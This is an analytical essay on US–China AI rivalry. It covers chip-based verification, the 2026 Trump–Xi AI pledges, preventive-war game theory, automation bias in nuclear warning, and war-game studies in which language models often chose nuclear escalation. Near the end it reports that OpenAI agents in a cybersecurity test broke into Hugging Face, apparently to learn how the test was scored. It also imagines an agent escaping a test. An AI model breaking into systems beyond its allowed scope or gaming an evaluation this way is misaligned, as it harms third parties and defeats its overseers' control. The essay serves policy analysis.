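An inspection would be much less intrusive if a machine revealed only the answer to one agreed question. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips designed to do this. Each chip would have an added "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could report what the chip had done in a form outsiders could verify, and could also enforce limits on what the chip did next.

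The United States and China might, for example, agree to limit the computing power a company could use to train a model. The chips in a data centre would record how much work they had done and sign the record with a cryptographic key. Chinese inspectors could check the signature to confirm that the company had stayed below the limit, without seeing the model, its training data or its purpose. If someone opened the casing to change the record, the chip would disable itself.

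This would avoid much of the dead zone if both governments trusted the chip. But each would worry that the other had hidden a backdoor in the design. The worry has some basis, since cryptographers have long suspected that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the chip together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each chip could contain two guarantee processors, one made by each side, and shut down if their outputs didn't match. Then neither side would have to trust the other's processor. Aarne and Petrie expect the extra cost to be bearable if, for instance, security rose from 5% to 10% of a chip's price.

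Both sides would still have to trust the casing that protects the chip. Engineers can check much of a processor's logic mathematically, but the science of physical protection is less established. Existing commercial designs face thieves and hackers, whereas a government can spend years and billions of dollars on opening one chip in its own laboratory.

The factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident inspectors from each bloc, and detailed tests on a random sample of about one in 1,000 finished devices. If the tests always detect tampering, the chance of catching at least one tampered device depends on how many there are.

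| Tampered devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A secret programme to train a leading model would need many chips, so sampling would probably expose it. But Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system. Sampling would almost never catch this, so the other safeguards would have to catch it.

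Another gap is that companies have already installed millions of AI chips without any such guarantee, and a government could collect some of them in an unregistered data centre. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to look for violations. Because China is trying to make its own chips, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to those in Taiwan, which make most of the world's advanced chips.

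They think a basic version could grow fairly quickly, while a very high level of confidence would take longer. Even then, the chips would be more useful for verifying how companies train large models than how armies use them. The rules probably wouldn't cover small processors like those in drones. Guaranteed chips could show that neither country was racing to superintelligence in a registered data centre, but they couldn't show which country had the better drone swarm.

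### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI became more prominent each time. After the May summit in Beijing, China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI but gave no date. The United States had made no similar announcement when the Center for Strategic and International Studies published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The summit also set up new boards to manage economic disputes, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, they appeared to leave AI, advanced chips and military technology "outside the room".

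The September summit in Washington went further. As it ended, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the leaders had reached no formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. The two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

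If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's network, American officials could use a channel between the two governments to explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an attack. China would still have to decide whether to believe them. Neither government has to report anything in particular, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

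The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced what Bessent described as an agreement on military AI. He said both presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This could be much broader than the two countries' 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the two phrases describe different commitments, since a drone's choice to attack one truck is a military decision but hardly a major military action.

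The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control. The article doesn't mention a military agreement. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

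The AI balance would be very hard to verify. The same drone can wait for a person's approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and an officer who approves 100 targets in a minute is only formally involved. An American inspector could watch a Chinese exercise in which people approved every attack, but China could change the software setting afterwards.

The presidents did not resolve their harder disputes, over AI chips and export controls, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If the dialogue survives those disputes, it could start with what Fujimoto and Benz call confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting any weapons. For example, the two armed forces could explain how they test autonomous weapons or warn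 each other before large drone exercises.

Neither the US nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the broadest recent effort by other governments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November, The Next Web reported. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The agreement does not commit the US military to reveal anything, though a rival might learn something about American AI from the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which all signed.

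## Whether a shifting balance would tempt one side to attack early

A dialogue on AI incidents could, at best, help the United States and China understand how strong they are today, but each also has to think about how strong it will be in a few years. Rendall and colleagues note that writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on countries growing at different speeds, because a country that expects to fall behind may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Such a preventive attack could happen even if both governments agreed on who would win a war now and who would win later, so it doesn't require the mutual optimism that worries Amodei.

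### Why the rising side can't buy peace

Suppose China expects American AI to make the United States much stronger next year. The two countries could avoid war if the United States offered China good enough terms and kept to them. But a stronger United States could demand better terms, so China can count on today's offer only until the balance shifts. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell's 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem* showed how it can cause a war even when both sides know all the facts and a lasting deal would leave both better off than fighting.

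In a simple version of Powell's model, two states divide something worth 1. Let w be the share that the declining state can expect from fighting, after subtracting the costs of war, and let d be the weight it gives to the future, between 0 and 1. By attacking now, it gets today's w. If it waits, the most that the rising state can offer is everything this year, which is worth 1 − d. From next year, the rising state will concede only what the declining state could still win by fighting. The declining state therefore attacks if

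w today > (1 − d) + d × w next year.

If d is 0.9, this year counts for a tenth of the total. If w will fall from 0.4 to 0.1, waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19, while attacking is worth 0.4. The declining state therefore attacks, even if the rising state offers it everything it can. If w will fall only to 0.38, waiting is worth up to 0.44, which is more than attacking, so the two states can agree on a deal.

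The speed of the decline matters more than its total size. In the table, w always falls from 0.4 to 0.1, in equal yearly steps.

| Length of the decline | w after one year | Most that waiting can be worth | Choice in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.10 | 0.19 | Attack |
| 2 years | 0.25 | 0.33 | Attack |
| 4 years | 0.325 | 0.39 | Attack |
| 5 years | 0.34 | 0.41 | Wait |
| 10 years | 0.37 | 0.43 | Wait |

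A state whose decline takes five years or more also prefers to wait in every later year, even though it ends up just as weak as the others.

A patient government is more tempted to attack because it cares less about one good year. If d is 0.98, even the small fall from 0.4 to 0.38 leads it to attack, since waiting is worth only about 0.39. If d is 0.5, a government would wait even when facing the fall to 0.1.

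Whether AI could cause such a fast decline depends on what it changes. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists four things that enthusiasts expect AGI to provide: military and cyber power that other states can't resist, defences that stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. Cyber weapons and propaganda are mostly software, so a country could deploy them within weeks. Missile defences and economic growth would take longer because they need factories, launches and construction. In the same collection, Fearon suggests that AGI's most important military effect may be on how efficiently a country makes weapons. That would shift the balance over years, which is much safer than a sudden breakthrough in hacking.

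### How nuclear retaliation changes the calculation

If an attack were certain to bring nuclear retaliation, w would be far below zero. In the example, peace is always worth at least 0.1 to the declining state, because the rising state can offer it everything this year and it can't be left with less than nothing afterwards. So no decline, however fast, would make attacking the better choice. The declining state would also have less to fear from waiting if Fearon is right that its own nuclear weapons would still deter a rival with a large lead in AI.

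A limited attack on data centres might not lead to a nuclear war, but the attacker couldn't be sure. If w is 0.4 before counting this risk, and a nuclear war would cost 100 times what is at stake, a 0.3% risk would lower w to 0.1, the least that peace can be worth. The attacker would therefore need to be more than 99.7% sure of avoiding a nuclear war.

This reasoning is much weaker if leaders think their country's survival is at stake. A nuclear war might then seem only twice as bad as losing, and the same leaders could accept a risk of up to 15%. They might see the choice this way if they expected a rival's AI to overthrow their government or to enable the disarming strike that Pimpale describes. Nuclear weapons should therefore deter most preventive attacks over territory or influence, but they offer less protection when one side fears that AI will soon make its nuclear weapons useless.

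### American plans that came to nothing

American officials discussed attacking the Soviet Union and China to keep them from building nuclear arsenals. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make such weapons. Such talk increased after the Soviet nuclear test of 1949. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". A few days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, who had told a journalist he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week. President Truman rejected preventive war, calling it a weapon of dictators.

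Truman had practical as well as moral reasons not to attack. The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947. In 1949 a military committee studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. In the model's terms, the American w was low even during the monopoly. American officials also thought they had more time than they did. Intelligence analysts had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, almost four years later than the actual test.

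China's nuclear programme worried President Kennedy so much that in July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to ask whether the Soviet Union would act against it or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the balance, since the United States could retaliate overwhelmingly, and that bombing would probably only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

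The test showed how poorly the United States understood its target. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China had used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they didn't think was ready. Bombing the suspected plutonium site would have left the Lanzhou plant untouched.

Both cases fit the model fairly well. In the 1940s an attack was unlikely to succeed and the shift seemed distant. In 1964 officials expected the shift to be small, so w seemed unlikely to change much within a year. But moral objections and fear of a wider war also mattered, and we can't tell from two cases which reasons were decisive.

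Japan made the opposite choice in 1941, and Mueller cites it as a state that entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. The United States had cut off its oil and was building a much larger navy. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's strength in 1941 to about 30% by 1944. Many of Japan's leaders doubted that they could win a long war, but they thought waiting would be worse.

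Japan didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation. Neither did Israel when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, or when it attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A Chinese strike on American data centres, or an American strike on Chinese ones, would be much riskier than any of these attacks.

### Why the leader might be the one to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) list the conditions that push states towards preventive war, apply them to three scenarios, and find war unlikely in all of them. But they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats this finding. Americans discussing preventive attack, by contrast, often imagine China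 attacking as the United States pulls ahead.

Powell's logic offers one explanation for why a strong state may be more tempted than a weak one to attack before it declines. Suppose a strong state and a weak state, each facing a different rival, both expect w, their payoff from attacking, to fall by 0.05 within a year, and d, the weight they place on the future, is 0.9. The weak state's payoff from attacking would fall from 0.15 to 0.10. Waiting can be worth up to 0.19 to it, so its rival can easily offer enough to keep it at peace. The strong state's payoff would fall from 0.75 to 0.70. Waiting is worth at most 0.73 to it, so it attacks now. It can already win most of what there is to divide, which leaves its rival little to offer as compensation for waiting.

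A state with a monopoly on AGI would have other reasons for confidence. It would know what its own AI could do, and that AI might help it limit the damage from retaliation. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would be acting on a guess. But the United States was the stronger side in both the 1940s and 1964, and it did not attack either time. The stronger side may be more likely to attack than the weaker one, but neither is very likely to.

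Sabotage may be likely even if war is not. A government could use hackers, spies or hired criminals, and Mueller points out that some of these attacks would cost very little, so a government might try one even with a tiny chance of success. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter it, because a state that is losing the race might accept damage to its own AI projects in return for damage to the leader's. A government that feels pressure to act early is therefore more likely to start with cyberattacks than with missile strikes.

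### RAND's models of the race

Powell's model takes the shift in power as given. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, look at what might cause one. In their model, two countries simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to race by spending less on safety. The first to develop it gains A, and the other gains B by adopting it later. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the other has a smaller chance, x. If either races, both incur a penalty c for the risks of misuse, loss of control and conflict.

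Racing against a cautious rival brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24, and the result depends on whether c is above or below that.

| Expected outcome for one country | If c is 10 | If c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| It races and the rival is cautious | 74 | 54 |
| It is cautious and the rival races | 26 | 6 |
| Both race | 50 | 30 |

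When c is 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, a country does better by being cautious if it trusts its rival to be cautious, but it will still race if it expects the rival to race. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China. In RAND's model, that is true only if both governments think the danger outweighs the prize and each expects the other to hold back.

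The study also considers a race that lasts many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody reaches AGI, and the countries then earn something from their ordinary progress in AI. Let C be what a country earns in such a round if both are cautious, and F what it earns by racing alone. If each country keeps the same pace until AGI arrives, caution is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F.

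With c at 10, the second bracket equals 14. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a government must gain at least 1.6 more per round from caution than from racing alone. If the chance is 50%, it must gain at least 14 more. So restraint is hardest to maintain when both governments think AGI is near, which is also when a declining state in Powell's model has the most reason to fear the future.

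Countries can do better if they react to each other. Each could promise to stay cautious but threaten to race permanently if the other ever races. Abraham and colleagues show that this can work if AGI is far enough away and steady progress benefits both countries more than a race. But the threat is only effective if each country can detect when the other is racing, so this approach has the same verification problems as other AI agreements.

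The model can't show whether the loser would start a war, because it gives neither country the option of attacking. It also assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards, that both can control their companies, and that only one country reaches AGI first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that China might care more about using AI widely than about building the best model. If a country gained more by coming second than by coming first, the incentive to race would be quite different.

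*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, adds attacks to this kind of model. It starts with a single game between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result improves only when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of powerful AI. These dangers could give both governments a reason to cooperate against proliferation.

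Repeated interaction can support restraint in one of the two RAND papers but makes the rivalry worse in the other. Both results depend on payoffs that the modellers chose, so neither is a forecast. In both papers, a shared danger can make cooperation worthwhile. But the two governments themselves must see that danger as large, and a government convinced that it can control its own AI would give it little weight.

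### How people decided in exercises

RAND has also asked people to make such decisions, in an exercise called Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. Participants advised the US president, with someone playing the national security adviser. They first learned from American intelligence that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company announced that it had reached what it called AGI and asked for government help.

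Participants had to decide whether to believe either claim, and many wanted the government to have its own experts who could check. They disagreed about how a Chinese lead would harm the United States. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage considered riskier options more seriously, including ones that could undermine stability with China, and favoured a faster response that would bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

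Everyone received the same reports, so the different recommendations came largely from different beliefs about what AGI would do. The exercise is weaker evidence of how likely an attack is, because nobody had to live with the consequences of a decision. Everyone was also on the American side, so the runs couldn't show how Chinese leaders would have responded.

In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the AI race, players act as governments and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and the game's developers said this worry had grown over time. The players faced opponents who could respond, but the game's premise is that AI may transform the world, and players who accept it already hold the belief most likely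 to make a real government attack.

### When belief matters more than the balance

Leaders act on the shift they expect, which may not be the one that happens. If a government thinks there is some chance that w will fall from 0.4 to 0.1 next year, and that otherwise it will stay at 0.4, then with d at 0.9 and no nuclear risk, attacking becomes the better choice once the government puts that chance above 22%. A misleading intelligence report or an overconfident adviser could raise its estimate that high, even if its rival's AI project was about to fail. Leaders can also underestimate a coming shift. In the late 1940s, American officials saw little reason to hurry because they thought the Soviet bomb was years away.

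The newsletter Import AI describes an awkward choice for people who advise governments on AI. Convincing leaders that powerful AI will change the world may also convince them that a rival's project is worth attacking, but saying nothing would leave them unprepared. Staying silent would be hard in any case, because leaders have already heard that AI is important. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Rendall and colleagues. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI being able to outperform people at most tasks. However, the experts were predicting progress in general, which would shift the balance only if one country gained much more from it than the other.

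RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a study based on the history of nuclear proliferation and other power shifts, notes that not knowing what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong. But that uncertainty might equally discourage leaders from taking a great risk to avert a danger whose size and timing are unclear. In 1964 American leaders weren't sure what a Chinese bomb would mean, and they waited. A government convinced that the shift is large and close is more likely to attack and less willing to wait for better evidence.

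### Slowing or sharing the gains

The rising side can make an attack less attractive by slowing the shift. In the earlier example, spreading the same decline over five years instead of four was enough to keep the peace. This gives a leading country a reason, besides the need for testing, to bring new military AI into service gradually. But the leader would have to give up part of its advantage for a while, and its rival would have to notice the delay.

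Sharing some of the gains, even unequally, could also discourage an early attack. If the United States gave China enough access to new technology that China's w fell only to 0.35 instead of 0.1, waiting would be worth up to 0.415, slightly more than attacking. Mueller expects such rewards to work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Access to American computing power could meet both conditions, since the United States could cut it off after an attack. But China would worry that the United States might cut it off for other reasons too. Mueller points out that sharing is also risky for the United States, because technology that makes China less suspicious may also make it better at attacking.

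Rendall and colleagues mention a more speculative possibility, that AGI could help countries make binding commitments. For example, an AI system might control an agreed payment and release it even if a later president objected. That would address the commitment problem directly, but China would need good evidence that the United States couldn't secretly change the system.

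## Whether faster, automated decisions would make crises escalate

A government usually has months to consider a preventive attack, but in a crisis it may have only minutes to act. Both the United States and China are adding AI to the systems commanders use to understand what is happening and identify possible responses. The risk of escalation depends on which decisions AI influences and how carefully people check its output.

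### From sensor to order

A warning of attack starts with a sensor, such as a satellite that picks up the heat of a rocket engine. AI might recognise a launch faster than a person watching a screen. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that this could give leaders more time to think. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and software confirms the launch in one minute instead of four, a president has nine minutes to decide instead of six. But developers have no real nuclear attacks to train the software on, so they train it on simulated ones, and the software may fail when something happens that the simulations left out. An enemy could also hack it or feed it false signals.

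Analysts then have to work out what the signals mean. AI can compare satellite pictures, intercepted messages and troop movements, and may notice preparations that people would miss. It may also find patterns in unrelated events. Johnson (2022) notes in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* that earlier warning could let commanders make better-informed decisions, but could also help them strike first.

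Next, military staff give leaders a list of options. AI could suggest a cautious response that tired officers had overlooked, or predict how the enemy would react to each option. But its ranking of the options might rest on a mistake made much earlier. A symbol for "launcher preparing to fire" on a general's map may be several steps of analysis removed from the blurry photograph it is based on.

Finally, someone orders weapons to fire or lets software fire them. Some warships can already shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew might not have time to approve each shot. A mistake by one of these defensive systems can kill people, but it is much less likely to start a war than an automatic strike on another country's territory.

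### How well people check the machine

Stanislav Petrov prevented a possible disaster in 1983 by doubting his computer's warning. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to do the same, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants a reliable but imperfect computer aid for a simulated flying task. These participants did worse at monitoring than those without the aid. They missed events that it didn't point out, and followed its bad advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. An earlier study by Mosier and colleagues found similar errors among professional pilots, although pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often.

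Soldiers make such mistakes too. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had misclassified both planes as enemy missiles, and the crews had very little time to question the result.

More experience with AI may help people judge when to trust it. In a 2024 study, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly reluctant to trust it, people with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. Most participants were not officers, and none faced a real crisis. Officers have better training, but they can't practise on real nuclear attacks, so they may find it harder than pilots do to learn when their software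 is wrong.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, can make a better warning system more dangerous. Suppose a system produces one false alarm a year and officers catch 95% of them, so one reaches the country's leaders about every 20 years. If new software halves the number of false alarms but officers trust it so much that they catch only 60%, one reaches them about every five years. Militaries can reduce this risk by showing officers the software's failures during training and by keeping another source of warning that doesn't use the same software.

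### Why each side may hand over more

Suppose two navies face each other, and officers on both sides need two minutes to approve a shot. If one navy lets its software fire after five seconds, the other could lose ships before its officers had decided. Each might therefore switch to automatic fire because it suspects the other already has. Both would then have less time to notice a mistake, and neither would have gained an advantage.

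Johnson illustrates this problem with a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The United States deploys an AI adviser before testing is complete, and China deploys a similar one for fear of falling behind. At 6:30 one morning, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese drone vessel. By 7:20, the American system has detected cyber intrusions and Chinese missile launchers on the move, and it recommends a show of force. The White House sends a bomber. The Chinese system treats increased American communications as a sign of attack and recommends striking first with conventional weapons, which China's leaders approve at 7:50. Five minutes later, the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike.

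People authorise every major step in the story, but the two systems cause the escalation because each treats the other side's precautions as evidence of hostile plans. A story can't show how likely this is, and Horowitz gives several reasons to doubt that it would happen. Armed forces want weapons that work, test them strictly and dislike losing control over them. They already plan for the possibility of a quick defeat in a conventional war. Perry World House adds that militaries absorb AI slowly, because they have to change their training and routines as well as buy the software.

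Some governments might automate decisions to make their threats more believable. Payne (2026), discussed below, mentions experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz in which automated nuclear threats could seem more credible because people had less control over them. A machine would not hesitate to retaliate, as a leader might. That lack of hesitation would also make a false alarm much more dangerous.

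Horowitz thinks each country's confidence in its second strike will matter most, because a government that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has more reason to automate in dangerous ways. AI parity could therefore help if it kept both countries' retaliatory forces safe. But equally matched armies would still have a reason to automate conventional weapons, because a few seconds might decide a battle.

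### The first war games with language models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave in simulated crises. The models acted as the leaders of eight invented countries and could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Another model described the consequences of each decision. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five models tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, showed an initial rise in escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than aggressive ones, but some models escalated suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

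Max Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices. Payne notes that the models also failed to respond properly to differences between opponents. This is a serious weakness in an adviser, because a person might treat a cautious leader very differently from a reckless one.

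Those models are now old. They are evidence that language models can escalate in games, but poor evidence of what current ones would recommend.

### Nuclear use in 20 of 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of two nuclear-armed countries. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the action didn't have to match the announcement.

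In Payne's paper, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games as well. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear threats. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately.

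Nuclear threats and attacks usually failed to make the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those that reached tactical nuclear use or beyond. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior a great deal. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. It lost all its open-ended games against other models but won 75% of its games with a deadline. Payne can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the rest of the scenario's, because the two kinds of game involved different crises. Still, testing a model only in a slow crisis could give a misleading picture of how it would behave in a fast one.

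The simulation also created accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive action and telling only that model what had happened. Accidents occurred in 86% of games. Twice, they turned GPT-5.2's choice of a lower, though still extreme, level of escalation into all-out nuclear war. Its opponent saw the attack but was not told that it was accidental.

The results also depended on which models were playing. In one crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini quickly escalated to strategic nuclear threats, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Crises between governments with equally capable AI could therefore unfold very differently depending on which models they used.

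In the prompts, Payne gave the simulated leaders personalities, including a tolerance for risk, and told some that their opportunity might not come again. The games also rewarded victory. Real leaders have allies, advisers and families, and know that a nuclear war would kill actual people. Payne doesn't claim that real governments would behave like the models.

### The same question asked five times

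A much larger study gives a different impression. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts, half of them about escalation. They varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts and gave each prompt to every model five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time and nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time.

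Payne's games gave players many more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question does. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions between them. Even if each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in about 47% of games. That could explain part of the gap between the studies. The pressure of an opponent, the prompts and the different models could explain the rest.

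The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked once might get an alarming answer that the model would not repeat. Asking many times would reveal the disagreement but not which answer was right. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

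Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers for some models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four points for GPT and GLM. Which country the models advised made a larger difference. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy, so it isn't necessarily bias.

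Jensen and colleagues didn't ask human experts the same questions, and the multiple-choice format left out options such as asking for more information. The study is therefore better evidence that models give unreliable advice than that their advice is more warlike than people's.

No government is known to let language models command its forces. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios. But armed forces already use AI for advice. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon used it for intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. A military system with its own data and instructions might behave better or worse than the models in these experiments, which is a good reason to test the actual system with the officers who will use it.

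### What the 2024 pledge covers

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, it was the first such agreement between the two countries and followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having made some version of the promise.

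This promise was fairly easy to make, because leaders have little desire to give up control over nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch them. Perry World House points out that governments have disavowed letting algorithms launch nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to renouncing it. The Lima statement has no inspections or penalties.

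The pledge also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so both governments in Johnson's story would have kept it. A president could order a nuclear strike without breaking the pledge even after receiving a false warning from an AI, reading an AI's assessment that the enemy was about to attack, and choosing from a list of options that an AI had written.

The gap exists partly because governments want AI's help with warning and analysis, which might make some decisions safer. Nuclear warning systems have also used automation for decades, so a ban would need to distinguish acceptable software from dangerous AI. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy, which was in effect at the time of the Lima statement, went further than the statement by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. But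 a person who simply passes on an AI's conclusion would be in the loop without providing much protection.

Conventional strikes are another gap, because an AI-planned attack on ordinary missiles could damage command networks that also serve nuclear forces. Lim and Fearon see this danger in a blinding attack on China.

Trump and Xi met in October 2025, but no talks on the pledge followed, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), which urged officials to discuss AI in nuclear operations. The pledge that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would extend human control to major conventional attacks, but it doesn't clearly cover the quality of the advice people receive.

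The planned dialogue could help with that. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His administration has also pressed Anthropic to remove requirements for human involvement in military uses of its models, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group.

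### Attacks that nobody ordered

A promise about human orders also does little to prevent attacks that no human ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A METR investigation (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

If similar agents broke into a Chinese military supplier, investigators would see hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from American systems. China would probably have time to investigate in peacetime, but during a crisis it might treat the intrusion as the start of a larger attack, especially if the agents had reached a network connected to its nuclear forces.

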